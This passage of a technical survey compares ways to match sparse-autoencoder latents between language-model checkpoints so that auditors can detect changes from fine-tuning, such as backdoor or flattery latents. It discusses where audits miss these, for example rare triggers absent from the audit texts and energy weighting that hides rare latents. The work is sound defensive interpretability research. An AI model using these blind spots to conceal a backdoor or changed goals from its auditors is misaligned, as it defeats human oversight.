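| Rotates the French direction by 50 degrees | 0.64 | about 1 | about 1, if later layers have adjusted |
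| Makes the flattery latent active on new inputs | 1 | 0.5 | at most 0.5 |
| Gives the automatic-tests latent a new effect | 1 | 1 | low |

An auditor who used only decoder cosines would flag only the French feature, which is harmless. Causal similarity is the only score that would reveal both of the other changes, but it takes by far the most compute, because the auditor has to rerun the later layers for every latent.

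Activation similarity also depends on the auditor's texts. If they never contain a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor latent's activation profile is all zeros and its activation similarity to any other latent is undefined. Its decoder cosine can still be computed, as long as the SAE's training text contained the trigger often enough for the SAE to learn the latent.

### From scores to pairs

The simplest rule, nearest-neighbour matching, pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second. Take three latents in each, with these scores:

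$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.85 & 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rows are base latents and columns are fine-tuned ones. Base latents 1 and 2 both pair with fine-tuned latent 1, leaving fine-tuned latent 2 without a partner. An auditor might conclude that two features had merged and a new one had appeared.

One-to-one assignment matches each latent with a different partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total. Keeping the 0.9 match leaves base latent 2 with a 0.2 match, for a total of 1.4. Pairing base latent 1 with fine-tuned latent 2 and base latent 2 with fine-tuned latent 1 gives 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.3 = 1.95, the highest total of the six possible pairings.

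With thousands of latents, there are too many complete pairings to list, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one without checking them all. In effect, it subtracts amounts from columns that several rows match best, until every row can be paired with its highest entry without two rows sharing a column. Here, subtracting 0.1 from the first column is enough. The first row becomes (0.8, 0.8, 0.1), so base latent 1 can now be paired with the second column, which ties for its highest entry, while base latent 2's highest entry is still in the first. Every complete pairing uses the first column once, so the subtraction lowers every total by 0.1 and doesn't change which pairing is best.

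Assignment also pairs base latent 3 with fine-tuned latent 3, although their score is only 0.3, because every latent must have a partner. Researchers therefore add an acceptance threshold. At 0.5, they would reject this pair and record that base latent 3 "died" and fine-tuned latent 3 was "born". These labels describe the matching result, and the model may not have lost or gained a feature. For example, the rotated French feature has a decoder cosine of 0.64, so its pair is accepted at a threshold of 0.5 but recorded as a death and a birth at 0.7.

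Assignment can resolve a clash and still pair the wrong latents. If fine-tuned latent 1 continues base latent 1, as their score of 0.9 suggests, the algorithm has dropped a correct match to raise the total score.

The choice of matching algorithm may not matter much for decoder cosines. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching on dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on the same layer of GPT-2. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, 97.8% of the latents matched by either method were matched by both. Two latents rarely share a very close match, because both can have a cosine of 0.95 with a third only if their cosine with each other is at least about 0.8, which makes them near-duplicates. Gerasimov and colleagues preferred nearest-neighbour matching because it takes much less computation. The Hungarian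 algorithm's worst-case work grows with the cube of the number of latents, and for 65,536 latents the table of pairwise cosines alone has 4.3 billion entries.

Clashes are probably more common with activation profiles, since one broad latent can overlap with many narrower ones.

Papers also differ in what they count as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures for the same dictionaries. The first two are the average of each latent's best cosine and the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7. Both allow several latents to share a partner. The third and strictest, which the paper calls shared features, counts a pair only if two separate assignments agree on it and both cosines exceed 0.7. One assignment uses decoder directions, and the other uses encoder rows, the weights that determine when a latent is active.

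This brings in some information about when latents are active without running any text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar rule and proves that, given enough data, the two assignments will agree if both dictionaries approach the same well-separated set of features. Disagreement between the assignments about a latent is a reason to distrust its match.

### Whether matched latents have the same effect

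In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) directly tested whether latents matched one to one have similar causal effects, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs on the same layer from different random starts and matched their latents by decoder cosine with the Hungarian algorithm. Li then removed a latent, separately removed its match, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half as large as the change from removing the first latent.

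| Setting | All matched pairs that passed | Pairs with decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

When Li shuffled the partners, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, so the matches were not arbitrary. But many pairs that met even the strict rule, with both cosines above 0.7, had different effects.

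A formula in the paper shows why 0.7 is lenient. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation similarity, and $r$ the overall strength of the matched latent's activations relative to the first latent's. The squared difference between what the two latents add at the layer, relative to the squared size of the first contribution, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

For given $c$ and $\rho$, this error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. With a decoder cosine of 0.7 and identical activation profiles, the error is at least 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25 that Li set at the output. Keeping the error at the layer below 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. An auditor who wants matched latents to be interchangeable should apply a threshold to the product $c\rho$, and set it nearer 0.9 than 0.7.

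When computed at the layer, this error wrongly predicted the result of the output test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule that used the decoder and encoder cosines. An auditor can therefore screen pairs with fairly little compute and save the full causal test for important ones. But one pair with an error of 0.18 at the layer had an error of 0.45 at the output, and it kept failing on new images. Li tested image models and compared each model only with itself, so the screen could be less accurate for two language-model checkpoints, whose later layers also differ.

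The one-to-one restriction doesn't explain most of the failures. Li also let up to eight latents from the second dictionary replace one from the first, and the number of passes rose by at most five in any setting.

### Decoder directions that hardly move

High decoder cosines can also come from the way an SAE trains. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, saved checkpoints of an SAE as it trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model whose weights stayed fixed. The random starting dictionary and the finished one had a cosine of 0.895 when matched by decoder direction, but a similarity of only 0.13 when matched by activation profile. Judged by decoder directions alone, the SAE had learned little, even though its latents had come to respond to largely different tokens.

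Yang partly attributes this to large dictionaries having so many directions that even random ones pair up almost perfectly. That can't be the reason here, because among 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.13. More likely, the decoder directions stayed near their random starting values while the encoder learned when to use them.

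If auditors start both SAEs from the same random values to make them easier to compare, some of the decoder similarity could come from the shared start. Using different starting values avoids this problem but adds random mismatches, which also need measuring.

### Latents with a life history

The two scores can also give conflicting results for checkpoints from a language model's own training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at seven checkpoints from step 0 (random weights) to step 143,000 (the finished model). They matched features between consecutive checkpoints by running the Hungarian algorithm on the correlations between activation profiles over 20,000 tokens, and accepted matches with a correlation of at least 0.5.

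A latent counted as persistent if its chain of matches lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 persistent latents out of 2,408 active at the end, and the larger model had 49 out of 4,114. Of these, 37 in the smaller model and 29 in the larger were already present at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

Stecher and colleagues take this as evidence that training settles on a lasting backbone very early. Their definition makes that conclusion more likely, since a chain covering four of the six checkpoints must begin by step 40,000. They add that the share present at step 1,000 rises to 100% when a chain must cover all six checkpoints, but it must, because step 1,000 is one of the six.

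They then tested whether the models depend on these latents by removing all of them together, across all four layers. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of two other kinds of latent: non-persistent ones that were equally general, and specific ones. They measured generality by how many other latents' active tokens a latent's own active tokens covered. The table gives the rise in prediction loss, in nats, with 95% intervals:

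| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent, equally general | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Specific | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the persistent latents clearly mattered more. In the smaller model, their interval overlaps the non-persistent latents' interval, so the evidence that persistence itself matters is weaker. The paper also reports a 91-fold gap between persistent and specific latents in the smaller model, but that ratio means little because the smaller number is indistinguishable from zero.

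Nearly all the increase in loss in Pythia-160M came from removing 19 latents that were hard to interpret, many of them active on garbled characters or fragments of text. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval. Removing the other 32, which had clearer labels, raised it by 0.001. About a third of the persistent latents were also weakly active at step 0, before the model had learned anything. Even a random transformer passes information about the current token up through its layers, so some of these latents may only track particular tokens. They may be essential to the model, but they would be of little use to an auditor looking for changed goals.

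At step 1,000, the persistent latents' activation profiles already correlated strongly with their final profiles, but their decoder directions were nearly unrelated to their final ones. Someone comparing those two checkpoints by activation profile would therefore conclude that these features had barely changed, while someone using decoder cosine would conclude that almost all of them had been replaced. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions back into the finished dictionaries, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 nats in the larger, slightly more than when they removed the latents.

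Some of the early agreement in activation profiles comes from selection. The researchers matched latents by activation profile and kept the chains that lasted, so the surviving latents were bound to have fairly stable profiles. Matching by decoder cosine would have favoured latents with stable directions instead. Early training may also rotate a layer's whole coordinate system, which would change every decoder direction without changing what any feature does. Fine-tuning a finished model should cause much less of this rotation. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will rotate decoder directions and leave activation profiles mostly intact, but they haven't tested this.

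Their SAEs were also trained on very little data. The stated schedule was 4,000 batches of 64, or 256,000 activations, but an appendix gives the total as 128,000 tokens. Each Pythia-160M dictionary had 49,152 latents, so it had at most about five training examples per latent. Many apparent births and deaths could come from this poor training. Repeating the analysis from other random starts changed the number of persistent latents by at most 12%, but different latents may have persisted each time. The study also considered only latents active on at least 0.5% of tokens, so it would have left out any backdoor latent that fires less often.

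Saying that unmatched features "died" can be very misleading. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active latents fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's predictions kept improving. The layer's activations had become concentrated in far fewer directions, and the SAE could no longer reconstruct them. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction was worse than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE for ten times as long hardly changed the number of active latents, so more data alone would not have fixed the problem. Because the dictionary had stopped working, the missing matches are almost no evidence of which features the model had lost.

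### Errors add up along a chain

A chain through seven checkpoints has six links. If each match is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the whole chain is correct with probability

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53 .$$

To keep 90% of chains intact, each match would have to be correct more than 98% of the time. Fewer chains break if errors fall mostly on the same latents. If half the latents always match correctly and the other half do so 80% of the time, the average accuracy per match is still 90%, but 63% of chains stay intact.

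A chain of matches can drift even when each match is correct. If a latent's activation profile changes at each step, and each change is unrelated to earlier ones, the correlation between the first and last profiles is the product of the correlations at each step. Six matches that each just pass a threshold of 0.5 would leave a correlation of only about 0.016. An auditor should therefore also match the first and last checkpoints directly and distrust any chain whose ends don't match.

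Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, avoided chains by comparing every checkpoint with a chosen reference. They trained a small image classifier for 300 epochs (passes through its training data) and trained SAEs with 960 latents on each of its 12 layers at many checkpoints. To look for a reference latent at another layer or checkpoint, they computed two scores and kept the higher one. For the first, they ran the frozen reference SAE at the other location and correlated the latent's activations there with its activations at the reference. The second was the latent's highest correlation with any latent in the other location's own SAE.

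Using both scores helps because a frozen SAE can miss a feature that has rotated, and a separately trained one may never have learned it. But the highest of nearly a thousand noisy correlations tends to be too high, and taking the larger of two scores adds to this bias. The study also counted a latent as present wherever its score reached half of its own best score, so a latent with no good counterpart at any checkpoint could still be counted as present at some of them.

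With those reservations, the results suggest that features can change layers. Järve and colleagues define migration as a change in the layer where a feature is easiest to detect. Most migration happened early in training and was towards earlier layers, by an average of about 2.5 layers in the regions where it was strongest. At most about 4% of the latents from any layer and checkpoint migrated deeper. Features in the deeper layers settled sooner. The researchers didn't study fine-tuning or repeat the experiment with other random seeds. If fine-tuning does move features in this way, an auditor who compares each layer only with the same layer in the other checkpoint could mistake a feature's move from layer 10 to layer 8 for a death in layer 10 and a birth in layer 8.

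*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) had earlier matched the public SAEs for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B by one-to-one assignment, using only the SAEs' weights. Activations grow longer in later layers, and in these SAEs much of that difference appears in the thresholds that determine when a latent is active. Before matching, the researchers therefore multiplied each decoder direction by its latent's threshold and divided the encoder weights by it. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged but scales the directions to account for the difference between layers.

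A language model compared the written descriptions of matched latents. Hardly any had the same meaning in the first ten layers, but agreement improved after that. From there, similarity faded gradually but remained noticeable for about five layers. Chaining the matches from layer to layer worked nearly as well as direct matching over short distances, but got worse as the distance grew.

Matching worked best when about 70 latents were active per token, and differences in sparsity between neighbouring SAEs seemed to make it worse. Li similarly found the fewest close matches in the setting with the most active latents. An auditor should therefore train both dictionaries with the same moderate sparsity.

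Balagansky and colleagues acknowledged that some features have no one-to-one counterpart. One reason is feature splitting. If a broad latent for legal text has split into latents for contracts, statutes and court rulings, a one-to-one assignment can pair it with only one of them. The other two will be left unpaired or paired with unrelated latents, however good the similarity score is.

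## Optimal transport and graph matching

Optimal transport can match the split latent for legal text with all three of its successors, because it lets a latent divide its weight among several partners. Researchers assign a weight to each latent and a penalty to each pairing, then find the way to move all the weight from one dictionary to the other with the lowest total penalty.

### A worked example

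Suppose the base model's dictionary has latents for legal text and French, and the fine-tuned model's dictionary has the same two plus one for the Zelphine pump. Each latent's weight is in brackets, and the weights in each dictionary add up to 1. The other numbers are the costs of moving one unit of weight between two latents, and they are low when the latents are similar.

| | Legal text (0.4) | French (0.4) | Zelphine pump (0.2) |
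|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text (0.5) | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| French (0.5) | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

Write $a_j$ for the base weights, $b_k$ for the fine-tuned weights and $c_{jk}$ for the costs. A transport plan is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{jk}$ is the weight moved from base latent $j$ to fine-tuned latent $k$. The best plan solves

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k .$$

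In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) compare optimal transport to shipping goods between warehouses. Every sender must ship everything it has, and every receiver must end up with exactly what it needs.

The cheap moves are 0.4 from legal text to legal text and 0.4 from French to French. Each base latent then has 0.1 left, and the pump latent needs 0.2, so both remainders go there:

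$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The total cost is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.43. Filling the pump latent entirely from legal text would force some of the French weight into the legal latent and raise the total to 0.57.

For larger dictionaries, researchers often add an entropy penalty, which makes the plan easier to compute:

$$\min_P \sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} + \varepsilon \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\log\frac{P_{jk}}{a_j b_k}.$$

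The penalty is zero when every base latent spreads its weight over the other dictionary in proportion to the weights there, and it grows as the plan becomes more concentrated. The solution always has the form $P_{jk} = u_j\, e^{-c_{jk}/\varepsilon}\, v_k$, and Sinkhorn iteration finds the multipliers $u_j$ and $v_k$. It starts from the table $e^{-c_{jk}/\varepsilon}$ and rescales each row to have the right sum. It then rescales each column, which puts the row sums slightly off again, and repeats both steps until all the sums are right. In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives

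$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.381 & 0.009 & 0.110 \\ 0.019 & 0.391 & 0.090 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A little weight now goes to poor matches. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would reduce this but make the plan more sensitive to errors in the costs. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that if no cost is wrong by more than $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta/\varepsilon$ of the weight ends up in the wrong place. With errors of up to 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 10%.

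### Where a new feature goes

Nothing in the base dictionary resembles the pump latent, but a balanced plan still has to match all of its weight to base latents. The only sign that the pump latent is new is its local cost, the average cost per unit of its weight, which is 0.35/0.2 = 1.75, compared with 0.1 for the other two fine-tuned latents.

The two base latents also appear to have changed, although neither has. Their weights fell from 0.5 to 0.4 because weights are shares of a total, and the pump latent accounts for a fifth of that total. The plan therefore moves a fifth of the French latent's weight to the pump latent, which gives the French latent a local cost of 0.46. An auditor might conclude that part of the French latent had come to represent pumps.

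Partial transport avoids this by allowing some weight to stay where it is. The row and column sums become upper limits, and the researcher chooses the total amount $s$ to move:

$$\sum_k P_{jk} \le a_j, \qquad \sum_j P_{jk} \le b_k, \qquad \sum_{j,k} P_{jk} = s .$$

With $s = 0.8$, the best plan matches legal text with legal text and French with French, leaves the pump latent unmatched, and has a transport cost of only 0.08.

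Choosing $s$ is difficult because we don't know how much has changed. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) computes the cost for many values of $s$ and chooses the point where the curve bends most sharply. In the example, each unit of weight adds 0.1 to the cost up to $s = 0.8$ and at least 1.6 after that, so the bend is obvious.

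In one of their simulations, a reference population had 100 units. One candidate contained matches for all 100, plus 60 units of noise, and another contained matches for only 80, plus 20 other units. Balanced transport gave the better candidate a lower correlation score (0.339 versus 0.415) because it had to match the noise too. Partial transport ranked them correctly, with scores of 0.715 and 0.645. The rule for choosing $s$ isn't exact, though. In another simulation, the true matches could carry 0.53 of the weight, but the rule set $s$ to 0.47, which left out about a tenth of them.

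Kapoor and colleagues also compared two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from different random starts. They generated pictures that activated individual units as strongly as possible. The pictures were nearly identical for the best-matched tenth of pairs and clearly different for the worst-matched tenth. On brain scans from two people, partial transport raised the share of correct matches for one pair of regions from 83% to 97%, but it used only 42% of the units. An auditor would have to examine the other 58%, since an unmatched latent may be new.

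The curve will also hardly bend if the only new latent has a tiny share of the weight. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when the curve is smooth, their rule tends to choose a value at one end of the range. A penalty for each unmatched latent should then work better. *Learning Partial Graph Matching via Optimal Partial Transport* (2024) uses such penalties for one-to-one matching. It proves that the best solution never contains a pair whose cost exceeds the combined, scaled penalties of its two members, and that a standard assignment algorithm can find this solution from an adjusted cost matrix. This limit applies to a pair even if its latents are rarely active.

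Unbalanced transport applies the same idea to weight that can be split across matches, penalizing any deviation from the required row and column sums. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that these plans are also stable under small errors in the costs, but they don't test them on SAEs. Kapoor and colleagues experiment on image models, brain scans and artificial data, so neither study shows how well partial matching works on dictionaries from before and after fine-tuning.

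### Equal weights

Khosla and Williams's version, soft matching, gives every unit the same weight and penalizes each pair by the squared distance between the two units' activation profiles. They proposed it for comparing networks of different sizes, where strict one-to-one matching is impossible.

Soft matching treats both networks alike, whereas nearest-neighbour matching tends to make a large network look similar to everything. Khosla and Williams give an example with two networks of three units each, whose profiles have nothing in common, and a third network of six units. Nearest-neighbour matching gives the small networks a similarity of 0 to each other but 1 to the large one. If the large network contains a copy of every unit in the small ones, soft matching gives each small network a similarity of 0.5 to the large one, because half of the large network's weight has no similar unit to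 match in the small network.

Soft matching does not improve on one-to-one assignment when the two dictionaries are the same size. The total cost is linear in the plan, so its minimum lies at a corner of the set of allowed plans, and with equal weights every corner is a one-to-one pairing. The latent for legal text would again keep only one of its three successors. Auditors usually train both dictionaries at the same size, so they would often run into this problem.

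Equal weights also count a latent that is never active as much as one active on every page. As Suvorikova and colleagues note, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, applied soft matching to the SAE latents of networks trained from different random starts. They also describe a nearest-neighbour score computed by choosing partners on one set of inputs and measuring their correlation on another. Using separate inputs keeps chance matches from inflating the score, and auditors could evaluate a transport plan the same way.

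### Weighting latents by energy

Suvorikova and colleagues instead weight each latent by its energy, the average square of its activation over a set of texts. Their cost is $c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho_{jk})$, where $\rho_{jk}$ is the activation similarity from the previous section. It is 0 for identical profiles and 2 for latents that are never active on the same token. The total cost splits exactly into one contribution per latent:

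$$D = \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad d_j = \sum_k \frac{P_{jk}}{a_j}\,c_{jk},$$

where $d_j$ is the local cost of latent $j$. An auditor can therefore start with one number for two dictionaries and trace it to particular latents.

The experiments compare SAEs trained on the same model and data from different random starts. The smallest model, TinyStories-1M, writes children's stories, and its SAEs have 64 latents each. Two latents from different SAEs were most active on words like "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the transport plan moved 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight, and the rest came from other latents.

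The two look like the same latent by the first figure but only half a match by the second, because the second latent has about 1.8 times the weight. That latent may be broader, or it may have exactly the same profile and be 1.34 times as strong, since energy grows with the square of activation. Overall strength affects the weights but not the cost, so a latent that only became stronger in fine-tuning would also draw weight from unrelated latents.

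#### Low-energy latents

In three larger models, Suvorikova and colleagues ranked the latents of each SAE by energy. The highest-energy latents, which together had half the energy, numbered between 2 and 16 in dictionaries of 3,072 or 6,144, and were often active on punctuation and common function words. They accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost, while the lowest-energy latents, which together had 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40%.

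Energy weighting therefore gives half the total weight to a handful of latents that an auditor probably doesn't care about. A backdoor latent with a hundred-thousandth of the energy could add at most 0.00002 to a total cost that is often around 1. Ranking latents by local cost avoids this problem, because local cost doesn't depend on a latent's weight. But in the larger models, low-energy latents had local costs 2.4 to 4.5 times their dictionary's average even without fine-tuning, so a new latent would have to stand out from them.

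#### The choice of texts and of ε

The transport plan also depends on the texts. With the SAEs held fixed, the average cost in TinyStories-1M was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families. Changes in the weights accounted for 64% of the difference, and changes in the latents' similarities accounted for the rest. In the larger models, the differences in total cost were small and had no consistent sign, but the plans changed. In each setting, between 55 and 73 of the 120 shares of weight tested differed significantly between the two topics. A statement like "98.75% of this latent went to that one" therefore applies only to the texts used to compute the plan.

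Most of the sensitivity to topic in TinyStories-1M came from the energy weights. With the same costs and penalty, the difference between the topics was 15 standard errors with energy weights and 1.5 with equal weights. Energy weights may help an auditor looking for an old feature that has become more active, because that feature's weight will rise.

Rare texts can make the results look more certain than they are. Suvorikova and colleagues simulated a case in which one document in 200 strongly affected the result. Of 200 samples of 64 documents, 145 contained no such document, and the confidence intervals from all 145 missed the true value. With samples of 4,096 documents, 93.5% of the intervals contained it. A backdoor trigger could be far rarer than one document in 200.

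The entropy penalty has a large effect of its own. When researchers compare an SAE with itself, all the weight should stay where it is. For TinyStories-1M this holds only when $\varepsilon$ is small:

| ε | Weight that stays on the same latent in a self-comparison | Effective number of partners per latent across random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | 68.8% | 24.0 |
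| 0.60 | 20.8% | 39.3 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the setting used for the main comparison of topics, the cost is about 0.38 when an SAE is compared with itself and about 1.0 for SAEs trained from different initializations. More than a third of the apparent mismatch is therefore present even when the dictionaries are identical.

A value of $\varepsilon$ that works for one model may fail for another. In self-comparisons at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, only 28–29% of the weight stays in place for Pythia-160M, compared with 73–81% for the two larger models. The figures for low-energy latents use that setting, so some of the cost may come from the penalty rather than from mismatch. Auditors should first run the self-comparison for each dictionary and lower $\varepsilon$ until nearly all the weight stays in place.

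### Comparing contexts

Activation similarity requires two latents to be active on the same tokens. A latent for dogs and a latent for puppies might never be active together, and the pair would then have the highest possible cost. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses transport differently, so that such a pair can count as similar.

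They collect the tokens on which a latent is most active and weight each token by how strongly the latent activates on it. Each token's position in a shared space is the model's activation vector for it at a chosen layer. A latent then becomes a weighted cloud of points, and the distance between two latents is how far the weight in one cloud must move to match the other. The clouds for dogs and puppies would be close together even if they had no token in common. Doubling all of a latent's activations doesn't change its distance from other latents, because only the relative weights matter.

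Cao and colleagues tested the method by matching SAE latents between layers of one model. A language model wrote a description of each latent from the text that activated it, then judged whether matched descriptions meant the same thing. The table gives the percentage judged similar, out of 100 matches per setting:

| Layers | Semantic transport | Decoder cosine | Balagansky and colleagues' method | Estimated causal influence |
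|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

The advantage is large in Gemma and small in GPT-2. Cao and colleagues' error bars cover only variation between repeated judgements. With 100 latents, sampling alone adds an error of up to about five percentage points, so the gaps of one to three points in GPT-2 could be due to sampling error.

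The two models' SAEs were also trained on different activations. The GPT-2 SAEs used the running activation $h_\ell$, which carries directions forward from layer to layer. The Gemma SAEs used what each MLP adds, and there is less reason for two layers to add the same feature along the same direction. This may be why decoder cosines did so badly in Gemma. Two checkpoints compared at the same layer largely share their directions, so they are probably more like the GPT-2 case and could gain little from semantic transport.

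Cao and colleagues also replaced latents with their matches and measured the model's prediction loss. In each Gemma setting, all the methods gave results within 0.0003 of one another, too close to distinguish good matches from bad ones. A more convincing test with human judges used latents active on sums such as "5 + 3 =", whose meaning is visible from a ten-by-ten grid of the possible sums. For instance, a latent might be active whenever the first number is 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method produced each match ranked semantic transport well above the others.

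#### When the nearest match is reliable

The distances are estimates from a limited set of texts, so the nearest latent could be nearest by chance. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the true distances to the closest and second-closest latents. Cao and colleagues prove that if every estimated distance is within $\eta$ of the true one, the estimate picks out the right latent whenever

$$\Delta > 2\eta .$$

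The factor of two arises because errors can make the closest latent appear $\eta$ further away than it is and another appear $\eta$ closer. The same argument works with the estimated gap, which an auditor can observe. If the two smallest estimated distances are 0.30 and 0.42, the closest latent has been identified correctly as long as the errors are below 0.06.

This condition guarantees only that more text would not change the match. A new latent also has a nearest neighbour, which may be much closer than any other latent, so an auditor also needs a limit on the distance itself. The match also depends on the choice of shared space. In the base model's activations, text about the Zelphine pump may lie close to text about other machinery, so the new pump latent could look like a good match for an old one. The fine-tuned model's activations might separate the two kinds of text better.

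### Matching relations among features

All the methods so far score a base latent against a fine-tuned latent directly. Graph matching also uses the relations among latents within each dictionary. Suppose the base model's latents for contracts and court rulings have a similarity of 0.6, contracts and French 0.2, and rulings and French 0.1. In the fine-tuned model, three unlabelled latents have similarities of 0.1 between $x$ and $y$, 0.6 between $x$ and $z$, and 0.2 between $y$ and $z$. Only one matching preserves these similarities, contracts with $z$, rulings with $x$ and French with $y$, and it can be found without comparing any base latent directly with a fine-tuned one.

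Let $A$ hold the similarities within the base dictionary, $B$ those within the fine-tuned dictionary, and $S$ the direct similarities between the two. The quadratic assignment problem is to find the one-to-one pairing $P$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i,k} S_{ik}P_{ik} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,j,k,l} A_{ij}\,B_{kl}\,P_{ik}\,P_{jl} .$$

The first sum is the one-to-one assignment objective from the previous section. The second adds $A_{ij}B_{kl}$ whenever $i$ is paired with $k$ and $j$ with $l$, so it rewards assignments that match strongly related pairs of latents with strongly related pairs. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the relations count.

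No known algorithm solves this problem efficiently in general. A common approximation, FAQ (fast approximate quadratic assignment), starts from a table in which every latent is spread evenly over all possible partners. It scores each possible pair by how well the pair agrees with the current table, then uses these scores to solve an ordinary one-to-one assignment problem. It moves the table part of the way towards that assignment and repeats. When the table stops improving, FAQ rounds it to the nearest one-to-one pairing. The result can depend on the starting point, because the procedure may stop at a pairing that no small step improves, even though a better one exists.

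Gromov-Wasserstein distance is the transport version. With $A$ and $B$ now holding distances instead of similarities, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (A_{ij}-B_{kl})^2\,P_{ik}\,P_{jl}$$

over transport plans, so latents can have different weights and divide among several partners. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola used it in 2018 to align word vectors from different languages without a dictionary of translations.

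Relations between latents are most useful when two models have different coordinate systems, because rotating a whole layer doesn't change the cosines within each dictionary. Graph matching might therefore be able to use the SAEs' weights alone to pair the latents from early and late pretraining whose decoder directions Stecher and colleagues found nearly unrelated. Relations probably help less after fine-tuning, which should rotate a layer much less.

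They could even do harm in an audit. Suppose the flattery latent has started to activate alongside latents for users' essays and code. Because its relations have changed, the second sum would favour pairing it with another latent whose relations look more like the old ones. The method would then hide the change the auditor wants to find. It seems safer to match latents by other evidence first and compare their relations afterwards.

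In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) used quadratic assignment to evaluate KronSAE, an SAE in which a latent can be active only if two shared components are both active. They generated artificial features correlated in known groups, compressed them with a small network and trained SAEs on the result. They matched each SAE's decoder directions with the network's directions, then measured how well the similarities among the matched directions reproduced the original groups. KronSAE reproduced the groups better than an ordinary SAE.

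The score was the RV coefficient, which, like CKA, is the cosine between two similarity tables. Quadratic assignment reorders one table to agree with the other as closely as possible, so the matching step raises such scores. Both designs had the same advantage, so their ranking is still informative, but a control with random directions would show how much of each score came from the matching. As Kurochkin and colleagues say, the experiment also used the kind of grouped structure that KronSAE was built to capture.

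### Matching layers and checkpoints as well

*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) uses transport at several levels. For every pair of layers in two networks, it computes the cost of matching their neurons. These costs form a smaller table, which a second transport problem uses to match the layers. A third level can match checkpoints in the same way.

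The test of all three levels used two Pythia-14M models trained from different random starts, with 154 checkpoints each. There are 23,716 pairs of checkpoints, and each requires solving a separate transport problem for every pair of layers. The transport plan mostly matched checkpoints from about the same point in training. Matching each checkpoint separately to its closest partner did not produce this pattern.

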